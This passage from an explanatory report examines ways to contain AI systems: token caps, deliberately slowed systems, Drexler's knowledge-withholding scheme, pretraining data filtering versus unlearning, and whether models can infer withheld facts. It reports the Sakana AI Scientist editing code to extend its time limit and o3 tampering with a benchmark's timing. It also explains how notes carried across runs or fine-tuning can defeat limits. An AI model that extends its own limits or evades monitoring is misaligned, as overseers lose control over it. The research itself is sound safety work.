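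McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, keeping the total budget the same. They counted the ten runs as a success if any of them succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, splitting the largest budget raised success from 42% to 61%. On TerminalBench, where agents carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer, it raised success only from 66% to 72%. Splitting helped on TerminalBench only once the total reached between 5 and 10 million tokens, because with smaller totals each run was too short to get far. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on TerminalBench with ten short runs than with one long one.

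A cap on each run therefore offers some protection on tasks in which each step builds on the last, and the newest models depend more on having one long run. But people who want to misuse a model can use more tokens in total by starting more runs. At 50 million tokens, AISI's hacking runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so an attacker could afford many of them. The attacker also needs a way to recognise the successful run, which is easy when an attack either works or doesn't. It would be much harder to find the successful design among a thousand drug designs, whose effects take years to appear.

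Short runs become more powerful when each one can start where the last one stopped. McFadyen and colleagues kept their agents working in a similar way. Whenever the record of a run exceeded 130,000 tokens, the program replaced the older part with a summary written by the model. Each call to the model had a reasoning budget of only 16,000 tokens, but some runs reached 30 million tokens. An agent could do much the same across separate runs by saving notes in a file before each run ends. On a 32-step task like The Last Ones, one run might complete ten steps and leave a note for the next. Resetting the system's memory would prevent this only if the notes didn't survive elsewhere, such as in the agent's files or with a user who pastes them back in.

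Whether a developer sets the limit in hours or in tokens also matters. A limit in hours weakens whenever the operator buys faster chips. A limit in tokens avoids this problem but still weakens as models do more with each token. Neither limit binds people who run the model on their own machines, as anyone can with an open model. AISI points out that falling prices will let more people afford larger budgets.

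### Running a strong system slowly

Another proposal is to slow an AI's deliberation without reducing it. *Slowed ASI*, a post on an AI safety forum, treats a system's total intelligence as the product of its quality, its speed and the number of agents working together. A developer could keep the quality high and lower the speed. The post suggests computers that run on DNA or chemical reactions, because nobody could speed these up beyond a certain point. Its example is a hypothetical plant that would take 30 or 40 years to produce a theory as good as Einstein's relativity. People would have time to follow the plant's work and intervene.

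By the post's own formula, anyone who can run ten slow copies could make up for a tenfold loss of speed, at least on work the copies can divide. A commenter suggested that it would be easier to slow down ordinary computers. The author agreed that this would be a good way to test the idea but doubted it would be safe, because a more efficient algorithm might let an old, slow computer think faster than a person; decades-old pocket calculators can already multiply faster than any person.

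The author later tried the idea in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which both sides build bases and armies in real time. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI, played through a text version of the game. In earlier experiments, the game had paused until the model responded, and the model had won 11 of 20 games against a fairly strong built-in opponent. When the game no longer paused, the model lost to that opponent every time, although it took only about six seconds to respond. The author then added further delays, and the model lost even to the weakest opponent. Its orders still made sense. For example, it detected an attack on its base and ordered reinforcements, but by then the situation had changed.

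A critic replied that such experiments make slowed systems look weaker, and therefore safer, than they are, because the model had never learned to play at a speed disadvantage. A fast player can direct each unit individually, while a slow one would do better to build defences that fire automatically and concentrate on its economy and long-term plans. The critic compared this with chess experiments in which Stockfish starts without its queen and plays badly, partly because its training never included such positions. A fairer test would train agents from scratch at many speeds, in a much simpler game, so that they could learn how to play slowly. The author thought that a reasoning model might not need this training, because it could work out that it was too slow and change its strategy.

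Either way, the game results probably overstate how much protection slowness gives. Tests of token budgets have the same problem. A developer will probably overestimate what a budget achieves if they test only models that are cut off when they reach it, and none that have learned to work within it.

Slowing a system down also protects only against harm that depends on speed. In the drug example, a slowed system would compare the same molecules and return the same compound that ruins the liver, only later. A slow hacking attack gives defenders more time to notice it, but measurements so far provide little evidence of how much this helps. Until recently, AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so an attacker that took a week faced no more opposition than one that took an hour.

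### The incentive to extend the limit

More time and computing power help with almost any goal, whether a system plays chess, runs a business or designs drugs. Bostrom and others therefore expect systems with very different goals to seek the same resources, a tendency he calls instrumental convergence. If a system plans ahead and can affect how its developers run it, extending its own time limit may be one of its better options.

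The incentive to gain more time is strongest in an agent that works on a hard task for a long time and can edit the files that control its own run. A model that answers a single question without tools has no way to extend its time. A system that loses points for every second it uses, like the one in *Summoning the Least Powerful Genie*, may do better by finishing early.

In 2024, the Japanese company Sakana AI released the AI Scientist, a program that ran its own machine-learning experiments. When experiments exceeded its time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. OpenAI's o3 has since tampered with the timing in METR's graphics-chip test. In both cases the clock was an obstacle to a good result, so neither case shows that a system valued computing power for its own sake. But an agent may remove a limit it can edit even if it has no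 wider ambition, so the program that counts the tokens and stops the run has to be somewhere the agent can't change it.

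## What happens when knowledge is withheld from a model?

Developers who withhold knowledge from a system hope to change what it can find at all, whereas a time limit leaves its ability intact. In the search model, a time limit reduces the number of draws, while missing knowledge lowers h, the chance that a single draw is harmful. An AI drug designer that knows nothing about regulators is unlikely to find a plan to exploit them, even in fifty million draws. But missing knowledge can also lower s, the chance that a draw is acceptable, because harmless plans depend on many of the same facts.

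### Drexler's scheme

*MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) contains the most detailed early plan for withholding knowledge. Drexler assumed that AI systems can already improve themselves, that nobody understands what they contain, and that companies will use them anyway.

Drexler's scheme begins by asking a powerful AI to make another AI as small as possible (its "minimum description length", or MDL), provided the result can still learn a wide range of subjects. Developers would normally ask it to make the other AI smarter. Facts take up a lot of space and are easy to teach later, so the rewriting would discard them and keep the ability to learn. Drexler compares this with infants, who can learn any language without being born knowing its words. The compressed learner would probably keep some mathematics, logic and statistics. It would lose history, biology and even chemistry,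 which depends on measured quantities such as the mass of the electron.

Developers would then teach copies of this nearly empty learner, giving each copy only the knowledge it needs for its specialty. Drexler calls this knowledge metering. One copy might learn to prove theorems and another to design hypersonic aircraft. Developers could compress each specialist again after training, which could remove its ability to learn more.

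The tasks also carry information. A system would learn a good deal about the company and its patients from a thousand requests for new drugs. Drexler would therefore save each specialist's state once and start every task from that saved copy, so that no information accumulates between tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Drexler thanks for conversations about the work, made the similar suggestion of resetting an AI after each answer. A system that can't remember its earlier answers would find it hard to spread a plan over several of them. Drexler adds that a fixed starting state makes a system more consistent and easier to debug, so engineers may want one anyway.

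A system that restarts for each task never learns from its work. As a compromise, Drexler would let it store finished results, such as theorems or circuit designs, in a compact standard form that later runs can look up. The drug company could keep a catalogue of tested molecules without recording who asked for them.

Finally, developers would combine the specialists. In Drexler's engineering example, one specialist discusses the design with users, another turns their wishes into a physical specification, and others generate and test designs. The specialists that do the hardest work see only the specification. For a painkiller, the specification might consist of a protein to block and a list of organs to leave unharmed.

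### Why a plan needs facts

Drexler expects this to work because a specific plan about the outside world has to contain specific facts about it. A plan to mislead a regulator, for example, has to account for what the regulator reads and which results would make it suspicious. Such facts are contingent, meaning they could have been otherwise, so pure reasoning can't reveal them. Drexler gives the example of a system trying to guess the words of an unknown language. It couldn't tell whether to arrive at Chinese, Klingon or Chicomuceltec, an extinct Mayan language. A learner compressed until it holds almost no contingent facts therefore can't hold detailed plans that depend on them.

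The argument is weaker for crude plans. "Get more computing power" is short and requires hardly any facts, so a tendency to follow it might remain after the compression. The system could then turn it into a specific plan once it had learned something about its surroundings.

Drexler considers the objection that an untrustworthy AI could hide a plan inside parts that the task needs. He replies that a good compressor would replace those parts with simpler ones that do the same job, without anyone having to understand the originals. But the compressor is itself an AI system that nobody understands. To address this, Drexler would go back to an earlier saved version that gave no cause for concern. This assumes that AI systems learn to improve themselves before they become dangerous.

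He also acknowledges limits that compression doesn't remove. It can be extremely hard to judge what a system might infer from the facts it does have. Specialist systems that are safe individually could be unsafe in combination. Designing a circuit and planning a strategy both involve choosing means to an end, and there is no sharp boundary between them.

A simpler proposal withholds only knowledge about people. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes "STEM AI", a system trained only on science, engineering and mathematics so that it doesn't learn to model human beings. Without such a model, the system would have difficulty manipulating people. But this knowledge would be difficult to leave out completely, because people write scientific papers to persuade other people, and reports of drug trials describe how patients behave.

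### Filtering and unlearning

Drexler observed that machine learning in 2015 already separated learning ability from knowledge, since a compact learning program acquired its knowledge from a separate set of data. Language models have made this separation harder. They learn much of their reasoning from the same text as their facts, so a developer can't remove all of a model's facts and expect it to still reason well. Developers instead try to remove only a few dangerous subjects.

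Developers can withhold knowledge of a subject by filtering it out of the training data, or by applying unlearning to a model that has already learned it. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) compare the two methods in *Position*. Filtering works only if the developer finds nearly every document that teaches the subject, and a developer who later finds that too much got through has to retrain the model. Unlearning is much cheaper because it can start from an existing model and an incomplete set of examples.

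One unlearning method, called circuit breaking, trains small additions to the model on two collections of text, one ordinary and one dangerous. The additions learn to leave the model's internal activity unchanged on ordinary text and to push it in an unrelated direction on dangerous text, which scrambles the model's processing of the dangerous subject.

Siddiqui and colleagues warn that such methods may only suppress knowledge, and that it can return, sometimes by accident. The usual way to bring it back is fine-tuning, training a finished model a little further on a small collection of text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues write in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer (each step is one small adjustment of the model's parameters) can consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind. They suspect that later training rarely changes a model's knowledge deeply,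 so fine-tuning only has to uncover what is still there. But if the subject was filtered out of the model's training data, an attacker has to teach it from the beginning.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove knowledge related to biological weapons. Each model was trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which contained more science and more question-and-answer examples. For safety, the researchers measured this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about background knowledge that is harmless in itself.

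The filter used a list of 6,178 technical terms and flagged any document that contained at least two of them. The strong version discarded every flagged document, about one in twelve of the total. The weak version did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but in the final stage a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and restored some. In a test on labelled documents, the list caught 98% of the dangerous ones, but roughly half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the training computation.

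A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always choosing the longest answer. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version, in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them. Guessing scores 25% on either version.

| Training data | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | Average on general tests |
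|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

On the harder version, filtering removed nearly all of the knowledge the test could detect. On the multiple-choice version, it removed 40% to 50% of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. The filtered models' remaining lead may partly reflect tricks for spotting the right choice, which would explain why it disappears when the model can't compare answers. General ability hardly declined, even though the strong filter discarded a lot of harmless text.

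The researchers then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of papers the filter was meant to remove. *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by EleutherAI, which led the project, reports that the filtered models improved but remained noticeably below the unfiltered one. The circuit-breaking model returned to the unfiltered level after a little fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological weapons had the same effect on it, but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. A company that fine-tuned the circuit-breaking model for a harmless purpose could therefore remove the protection without noticing.

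The attack was still small, taking about 17 hours on two chips, whereas training each model took about five days on 128. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run many more. They expect the shortage of good texts to be a greater obstacle than computing power. The WMDP questions and papers, which also cover subjects other than biology, cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Filtering therefore protects best against people who have a computer but no expertise, and less well against a government laboratory, which could write the missing texts itself.

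The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching the models falsehoods. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the dangerous papers with subtle or glaring errors, then mixed the results into the last stage of training. This worked no better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning the filtered models on the false papers often raised their scores. The researchers suspect that even wrong biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. They also think that rewriting each paper separately produced errors that didn't form a coherent false belief.

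### Supplying the missing facts

A filtered model can still read and apply dangerous facts that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the summaries, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant summary.

Circuit breaking did better here, because it disrupts the model whenever the subject comes up, wherever the facts come from. Combining it with filtering gave more protection against several other attacks than either method alone. But none of the models withstood an attacker who fine-tuned them and supplied the facts.

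How much this matters depends on whether the aim is to keep knowledge from people or from the model itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can look up dangerous facts for a model could also read them without its help, so the model may add little. That is less reassuring if the danger comes from the model. An agent with a web browser can fetch facts that no user gave it, so withholding knowledge from it means controlling what it can read as well as what it learned in training. Drexler's scheme controls both by design, while filtering controls only what the model learned in training.

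The same weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its model on its own computers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could filter a subject out of the training data, put the facts in a separate database, and give only trusted users access to it. A vaccine laboratory would then get a model that can work on viruses, while other users would get one with little knowledge of them.

### Anthropic's test of filtering

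In the same month, Anthropic published a similar study, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, in which Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. They trained pairs of models from scratch on the same number of examples, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Filtering lowered the score on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's lead over guessing. The researchers found no significant loss in general knowledge, programming, prose, mathematics or harmless chemistry and biology.

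The effect is real but modest, partly because the unfiltered model had little of the relevant knowledge to begin with. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether fine-tuning or a helpful prompt could restore the lost ability, so their study doesn't show how durable the effect is.

Chen and colleagues' choice of filter shows how hard it is to check one in advance. They compared six ways of recognising dangerous text, using documents that language models had written for the purpose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best, but it was too expensive to run on all the training data, so they used a much smaller model for the main search and tried Sonnet as a second check. The resulting model answered the dangerous questions slightly better than one trained without any filter. They suggest that real documents differed from the artificial ones, and that a short set of instructions may not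 capture what makes a text dangerous.

The agreement between the two studies is encouraging, but O'Brien, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, finds it hard to reconcile with negative results from OpenAI and calls for more open research. Companies rarely provide the details needed to explain the discrepancy. OpenAI filtered "hazardous biosecurity knowledge" out of the training data for its open model, as Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports. But EleutherAI complains that developers who mention such filtering don't describe their methods, how much they removed or what effect it had.

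### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published a rare comparison on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. This open model has nearly three trillion parameters, more than 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. While developing it, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security material in the general data for the middle stage of training and in the tasks for reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed the material from both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

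Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. In each task, an agent received a program's source code, the finished program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It had three attempts to exploit the flaw and run code of its own choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results:

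| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, released version | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

Moonshot's cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the upgrade from K3 still raised the success rate by about 48 percentage points, compared with the roughly 57 it would have added without the cuts. About five-sixths of the improvement therefore didn't depend on the material that Moonshot removed.

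Most of the improvement in hacking probably came from greater general ability. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with far more reinforcement learning across hundreds of subjects, and reports gains in all of them. To exploit a flaw, an agent must read unfamiliar code, form a theory about how it fails, and test that theory over many steps. Programmers do all of this when they fix bugs, so training on ordinary programming also makes a model better at hacking. The gains can be very uneven, though. The same upgrade raised the model's score on Moonshot's own test of long programming projects only from 56% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at programming could have missed the jump in hacking.

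Drexler's distinction helps explain why filtering seems to limit models more in biology than in hacking. Much of biology consists of contingent facts, like the words of a language, and a model that hasn't read them can't easily work them out. A hacker needs some such facts too, but many of the important ones are in the program being attacked. Moonshot's test supplied the source code and a hint, so it resembled the biology test in which the models could read the paper. Real attackers can often supply the same things, because anyone can read the source code of open software such as the Linux kernel.

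Moonshot's comparison doesn't show how a model would do if it had never read about hacking. The company made its cuts after K3's original training, so K3.1 Pro kept whatever K3 had already learned. Some of the jump could also have come from training that taught the model to use this knowledge better. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 did much worse than the leading American models when British and American government institutes tested its ability to write exploits. But K3 helped with such attacks without objecting, and a model that scores low may still have knowledge that later training brings out. A model trained from the start without security material might fall further behind.

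Still, the result suggests that withholding a fixed body of knowledge gives less protection as models improve, just as a fixed cap on tokens does. Maier explains that Moonshot wanted to avoid giving everyone a stronger hacking tool than the best closed models. The company wasn't trying to make its model harmless, and it also argued that an open model helps defenders check old code. Removing the material may have helped Moonshot avoid releasing a stronger hacking tool, but it didn't make the model weak, and nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

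### The safety costs of missing knowledge

A system can't deliberately avoid a harm it has no information about. Suppose the drug company removes toxicology from the training data so that nobody can use the system to design poisons. The system then also lacks the information needed to recognise that a promising painkiller destroys the liver. The filter therefore makes accidental poisoning more likely, even though it makes deliberate poisoning harder. Siddiqui and colleagues describe the same conflict in virology, where the knowledge that could help someone make a pathogen is also essential for vaccines.

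Models on a short reasoning budget sometimes overlooked harm that they recognised when they had longer to think, but more thinking can't supply a missing fact unless the model can work it out. Rather than withhold the knowledge from every system, a company could give it to only some of them. Drexler's engineering scheme already separates the specialists that generate designs from those that evaluate them, so the company could teach toxicology only to the evaluators. The evaluators would need to report which designs fail without revealing enough for the generators to learn how to design poisons.

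Withholding knowledge can also make a model's good behaviour less reliable. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two 2025 studies, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, that filtered toxic and other harmful text out of training data. Models trained on the filtered data were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered models given the same safety training. Both groups suggested that a model may have to understand bad behaviour to resist it. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, a model that has seen little of some behaviour represents it poorly, which limits what later training can do with that representation.

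O'Brien and colleagues ran further tests on the models from Maini's study. The filtered versions weren't consistently better at resisting fine-tuning, and prompts that contained examples of bad behaviour could make them behave badly. This looks inconsistent with the success of filtering in biology, but the researchers suggest that filtering works against knowledge and not against propensities (tendencies such as being rude or going along with harmful requests). A filter can remove a laboratory method because the method depends on precise facts that appear in few documents. Insults require only ordinary language, so a model trained without examples of them can still produce them, and it also lacks material that could help it learn not to.

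This explanation is plausible but unproven. The studies of toxic text used models with fewer than two billion parameters, and none of this work compared knowledge and propensities in a single experiment. The models in *Deep Ignorance* also weren't trained as chatbots, so the main experiments couldn't show whether missing biology knowledge would make a model worse at refusing dangerous requests.

Developers can label bad text instead of deleting it. In conditional training, which Chen and colleagues describe, developers put a quality label in front of each document. The model learns from all the text and learns which kind each document is, and the developers later ask only for the good kind. This keeps examples that may help a model recognise bad behaviour. It also keeps dangerous facts, which a clever prompt might bring out, so the method suits toxic language better than information about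 weapons.

The distinction also applies to text about AI misbehaviour. Chen and colleagues propose filtering out research papers that describe effective ways for an AI to deceive people, sabotage their work or hack its rewards, along with documents that encourage such behaviour. They hope this would make models less able and less inclined to misbehave, but they didn't test it. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, filtering is more likely to reduce the ability than the inclination. The details of how a company monitors its models are precise facts in a small number of documents, and a model that hasn't read them would find it harder to evade the monitoring. The general idea of a machine that cheats or rebels appears throughout fiction and the news, and a model needs no special knowledge to act on it.

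Removing every discussion of reward hacking could also make it harder to teach a model what reward hacking is and why it should avoid it. A model that understands the difference between cheating and solving a task may still cheat, as o3 did, but a developer can't train a model to act on that difference if the model can't recognise it. The more promising policy is therefore to withhold details of particular tests and monitoring systems but keep general discussion of how AI systems go wrong.

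## Can a capable system work out what it was not told?

Withholding the details of a monitoring system protects a developer only as long as the model can't work them out. A good detective can reconstruct a crime from a few traces, and nobody knows how much a far better reasoner could work out from the facts a developer doesn't withhold. Some researchers therefore expect restrictions on information to fail against a very capable system. Others reply that a system can't recover a fact that has left no trace, however intelligent it is.

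### Why any question gives something away

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion to *Thinking inside the box*, ranks three ways to limit what an Oracle AI can know or plan. Resetting the system after each answer is ranked most useful. Running it inside several layers of simulated computers, so that it can't be sure what is real, is second. Restricting its input is last, because the system could deduce a great deal from any question.

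Suppose the drug company asks for a molecule that blocks a certain protein, works when swallowed, keeps for two years on a shelf and doesn't harm the liver. The request doesn't mention people, but it implies that the drug's users can swallow, have livers and store goods for years. A system with enough knowledge of biology might also recognise that the protein carries pain signals, and infer that the drug is meant to treat pain.

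The company also can't measure how much information it has given away. The information in a text depends on its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it. A page of digits can look random and still come from a very short program. No general method finds the shortest program for every text, but a superintelligence would find shorter programs than people can. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* concludes that, outside certain closed situations, people could give away a great deal of information without knowing it.

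The paper makes an exception for cases where people put the same question to several different Oracles that can't communicate. A lie then works only if all of them tell the same one. Restricting their input helps because Oracles that don't know each other's goals are unlikely to choose the same lie.

### "That Alien Message"

The best-known argument for this worry is a short story, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008). On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, people see stars brighten and dim one at a time, about once a second. The changes form a binary message, which stops after seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits. The message is a picture of another universe. A second picture arrives ten years later, then a third. By comparing them, physicists work out the geometry of that universe and much of its physics.

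The senders live so slowly that decades on Earth are moments to them. People on Earth deduce what kind of creatures the senders are, talk them into providing internet access, and get laboratories in the senders' world to build tiny machines. All this happens within three days of the senders' time from the start of the conversation, and the senders never suspect anything. The senders represent humanity, and the people on Earth represent an AI that thinks faster and better than its makers.

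Yudkowsky also claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still favour Newton's simpler theory. He says it might think of general relativity after one frame, if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from a given amount of data. On average, one more bit can't rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But he thinks people wrongly assume this limit is close to what a clever human could manage.

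### When data cannot settle a question

The limit leads to a simple calculation. Suppose a secret is equally likely to be any of N possibilities, and a system has k bits of evidence about it. The evidence can take at most 2^k forms. The system's best guess depends only on the evidence, so it has at most 2^k different guesses available. Each of these has a 1/N chance of being the truth, so the system guesses correctly with a probability of at most

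2^k / N.

A password of eight random lower-case letters has about 209 billion possibilities, or a little under 2^38. With 20 bits of evidence about the password, the chance of guessing it is at most about one in 200,000, however intelligent the guesser.

That protection disappears if the system can check its guesses. The 20 bits still leave about 200,000 candidates, so trying them one by one would take about 100,000 attempts on average. A cap on attempts would then provide most of the protection. Evidence can also accumulate across tasks. If each task reveals one new bit, a system that remembers its tasks could know the whole password after 38, while a system that restarts each time never has more than one bit. This helps explain why resetting an Oracle might be more useful than restricting its input.

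The calculation also assumes that all possibilities are equally likely, as they might be for a password. But a simple law of nature is usually more likely than a complicated one. A 20-bit code can specify only about a million formulas, so 20 well-chosen bits of evidence could pick out one of them. A law that applies to the whole universe can therefore be easier to infer than a password.

Finally, only bits relevant to the question help answer it. An uncompressed frame from an old webcam, at 640 by 480 pixels and 24 bits per pixel, contains more than seven million bits, but none of them help a system work out the password. The dispute over the falling apple is about how many of those bits help it work out gravity.

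### The physicist's reply

In April 2023, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published the main reply, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* Titotal grants that the first few frames would be very informative. From two pictures of a slightly rotated apple, a system might infer that there are solid objects in three dimensions, and from a third, that their speed can change. Later frames quickly become less informative, and frame 21 shows almost nothing that the first 20 didn't.

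Worse, Newton's theory says that masses attract each other, but the video shows two apples falling straight down side by side without visibly approaching each other. To a system that has never heard of the Earth, this counts against Newton. If the apples weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, their attraction would move each one by about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal gives a tenth of that because of an arithmetic error, which doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with billions of times more force.

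Many other theories fit the same frames. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple. Even if the system considered this explanation, the video couldn't show whether the attraction weakens with the square or the cube of the distance. Astronomers distinguished Einstein's theory from Newton's using a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight during an eclipse. titotal illustrates the problem with pictures of an apple and of grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics made by programs that contained neither theory.

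The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky claimed only that the system would have general relativity on its list of hypotheses, and titotal mainly shows that the frames couldn't move it far up the list. A system can't build much on a theory that is one of thousands of candidates. But a system with a good list needs only a little relevant data to choose from it, so a developer who relies on withholding observations has to keep out even small amounts of relevant data. titotal also admits that no real AI would have so little to work with.

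### Data as the limit on prediction

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, makes a more general argument that thought can't replace data. He was answering Bostrom's claim that an AI could rapidly improve itself into a superintelligence. Benthall treats prediction as the use of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing data D:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D).

A system can predict better by computing this formula more accurately or faster, by starting with better prior beliefs P(H), or by getting better data. Its calculation can't be more accurate than exact, and the hardware limits its speed. Thinking can't improve the prior, because the prior is what the system believes before it learns anything from data. Better data has no such limit, but the system has to interact with the world to get it. Benthall concludes that policy should concentrate on who can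 collect and store data.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to withhold information, because data is the factor a developer controls. But the argument doesn't show how far below the ceilings existing systems are. If people extract only a small part of what their data contains, as Yudkowsky believes, a better reasoner could learn much more from the same restricted input before it came near the ceilings.

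### Facts that leave traces

Drexler's distinction between contingent facts and facts that follow from general principles is consistent with the calculation in bits. The vocabulary of an unknown language is contingent, like a long password, so a system needs evidence to learn it. A theorem follows from its axioms, so a system with enough computation can find it without further evidence.

Most facts about the world are between these extremes. Drexler says that a system can't infer a vocabulary from sources that are independent of language. But a system that had read dictionaries of other Mayan languages could guess many words of Chicomuceltec, because related languages share much of their vocabulary. Removing a contingent fact from the training data therefore keeps it from the system only if related facts are also missing or are too weak a guide to it.

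*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to expect such traces in ordinary text. It reports that even when a model correctly refuses to reveal a secret in its prompt, its harmless answers carry some information about the secret. This matters for any scheme in which one AI system knows a secret and writes instructions for another that shouldn't know it.

### Piecing together a censored fact

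Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether language models can combine pieces of indirect evidence to infer a fact. They had in mind a developer who deletes every statement of a dangerous fact but leaves indirect evidence of it, for instance in descriptions of standard laboratory methods.

In their best-known experiment, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on the distances between known cities and an unnamed one, such as "City 50337". The hidden cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The training data included 5,045 examples for each, all involving known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, with some random error in the distances. When asked to identify a hidden city, the model named the right one 56% of the time, without writing any reasoning. When asked to choose a food eaten there from a list that included foods of neighbouring countries,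 it also gave the right one an average probability of 57%.

Identifying the city takes only about twelve bits of information, because there are only a few thousand large cities in the world, and thousands of distances provide far more than that. The result is worrying because no single example gave the answer away, so a filter that judges documents one at a time would have had no reason to remove any of them.

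The models probably made the inference during training. When Treutlein and colleagues instead put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt, again allowing no written reasoning, GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities. A developer who reads a model's reasoning could therefore miss the inference, because it happened before the conversation began.

In other tests, models learned to define simple functions from examples of their inputs and outputs, even an unusual one such as x + 883. They also learned how biased a coin was from individual flips. It takes at least 122 flips to tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time with 90% confidence. The models' answers for the two coins differed in the right direction in 22 of 24 runs with GPT-3.5 and all eight with GPT-4. But the models did badly when the hidden fact was more complex, such as an unnamed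 mixture of two functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both models.

Treutlein and colleagues thought that models of that time were unlikely to make dangerous inferences this way, because such inferences would be much more complex than those in their experiment and real training data contains a lot of irrelevant text. Their experiment also withheld only the connection between Paris and a label, as GPT-3.5's earlier training had already covered where Paris is and what people eat there. The models in *Deep Ignorance* lacked the filtered biology, and their scores on the harder test showed no sign that they had reconstructed it from the other science in their training data. Those models were small, though, and larger ones may be better at such inference.

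Follow-up work has had similar results. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) trained models first on descriptions of fictitious chatbots, then on samples of a chatbot's behaviour. GPT-4o could infer which chatbot had produced the samples for some kinds of behaviour but not all, while the smaller GPT-4o mini did not show this ability. Training on narrow data can also change a model's behaviour broadly. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which training a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds made it behave in general as if it were in the nineteenth century.

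Sometimes a model that seems to infer an answer is only recognising it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a 20-billion-parameter open model from OpenAI pairs of competing scientific explanations and asked which one reinterpreted the evidence. Three pairs came from the history of science and two were invented. The model was right 87% of the time with the real names but only 48% of the time with the names replaced, when guessing would give 50%. Even then, it got relativity right in every trial, because the relativity formula contains the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2), which is recognisable whatever the symbols are called.

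In this small experiment, removing the names removed most of the model's apparent insight, so it had been remembering the answers rather than working them out. That is reassuring for a developer, but replacing names doesn't hide something with a distinctive structure. If the drug company deleted the name of its protein, a system that had studied proteins might still recognise the protein from its sequence.

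### Models that know only the past

Researchers can withhold a whole body of later knowledge from a model by training it only on text from before a certain date, then asking it about what came afterwards. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on knowledge up to 1911 to see whether it discovers general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The model assigned lower probability to descriptions of later events, especially events of the 1950s and 1960s, than to descriptions of earlier ones. According to The Decoder, its output expressed doubt that there would be a second world war and described a 2026 with steamships, railroads and penny novels. We would expect this from Drexler's distinction, since history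 depends on many accidents that nobody in 1930 could have deduced.

Surprise is an imperfect test of what information was withheld from a model. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model limited to text from before 1840, found that other models trained on old text also showed more surprise at later events, whether or not their training data stopped in 1840.

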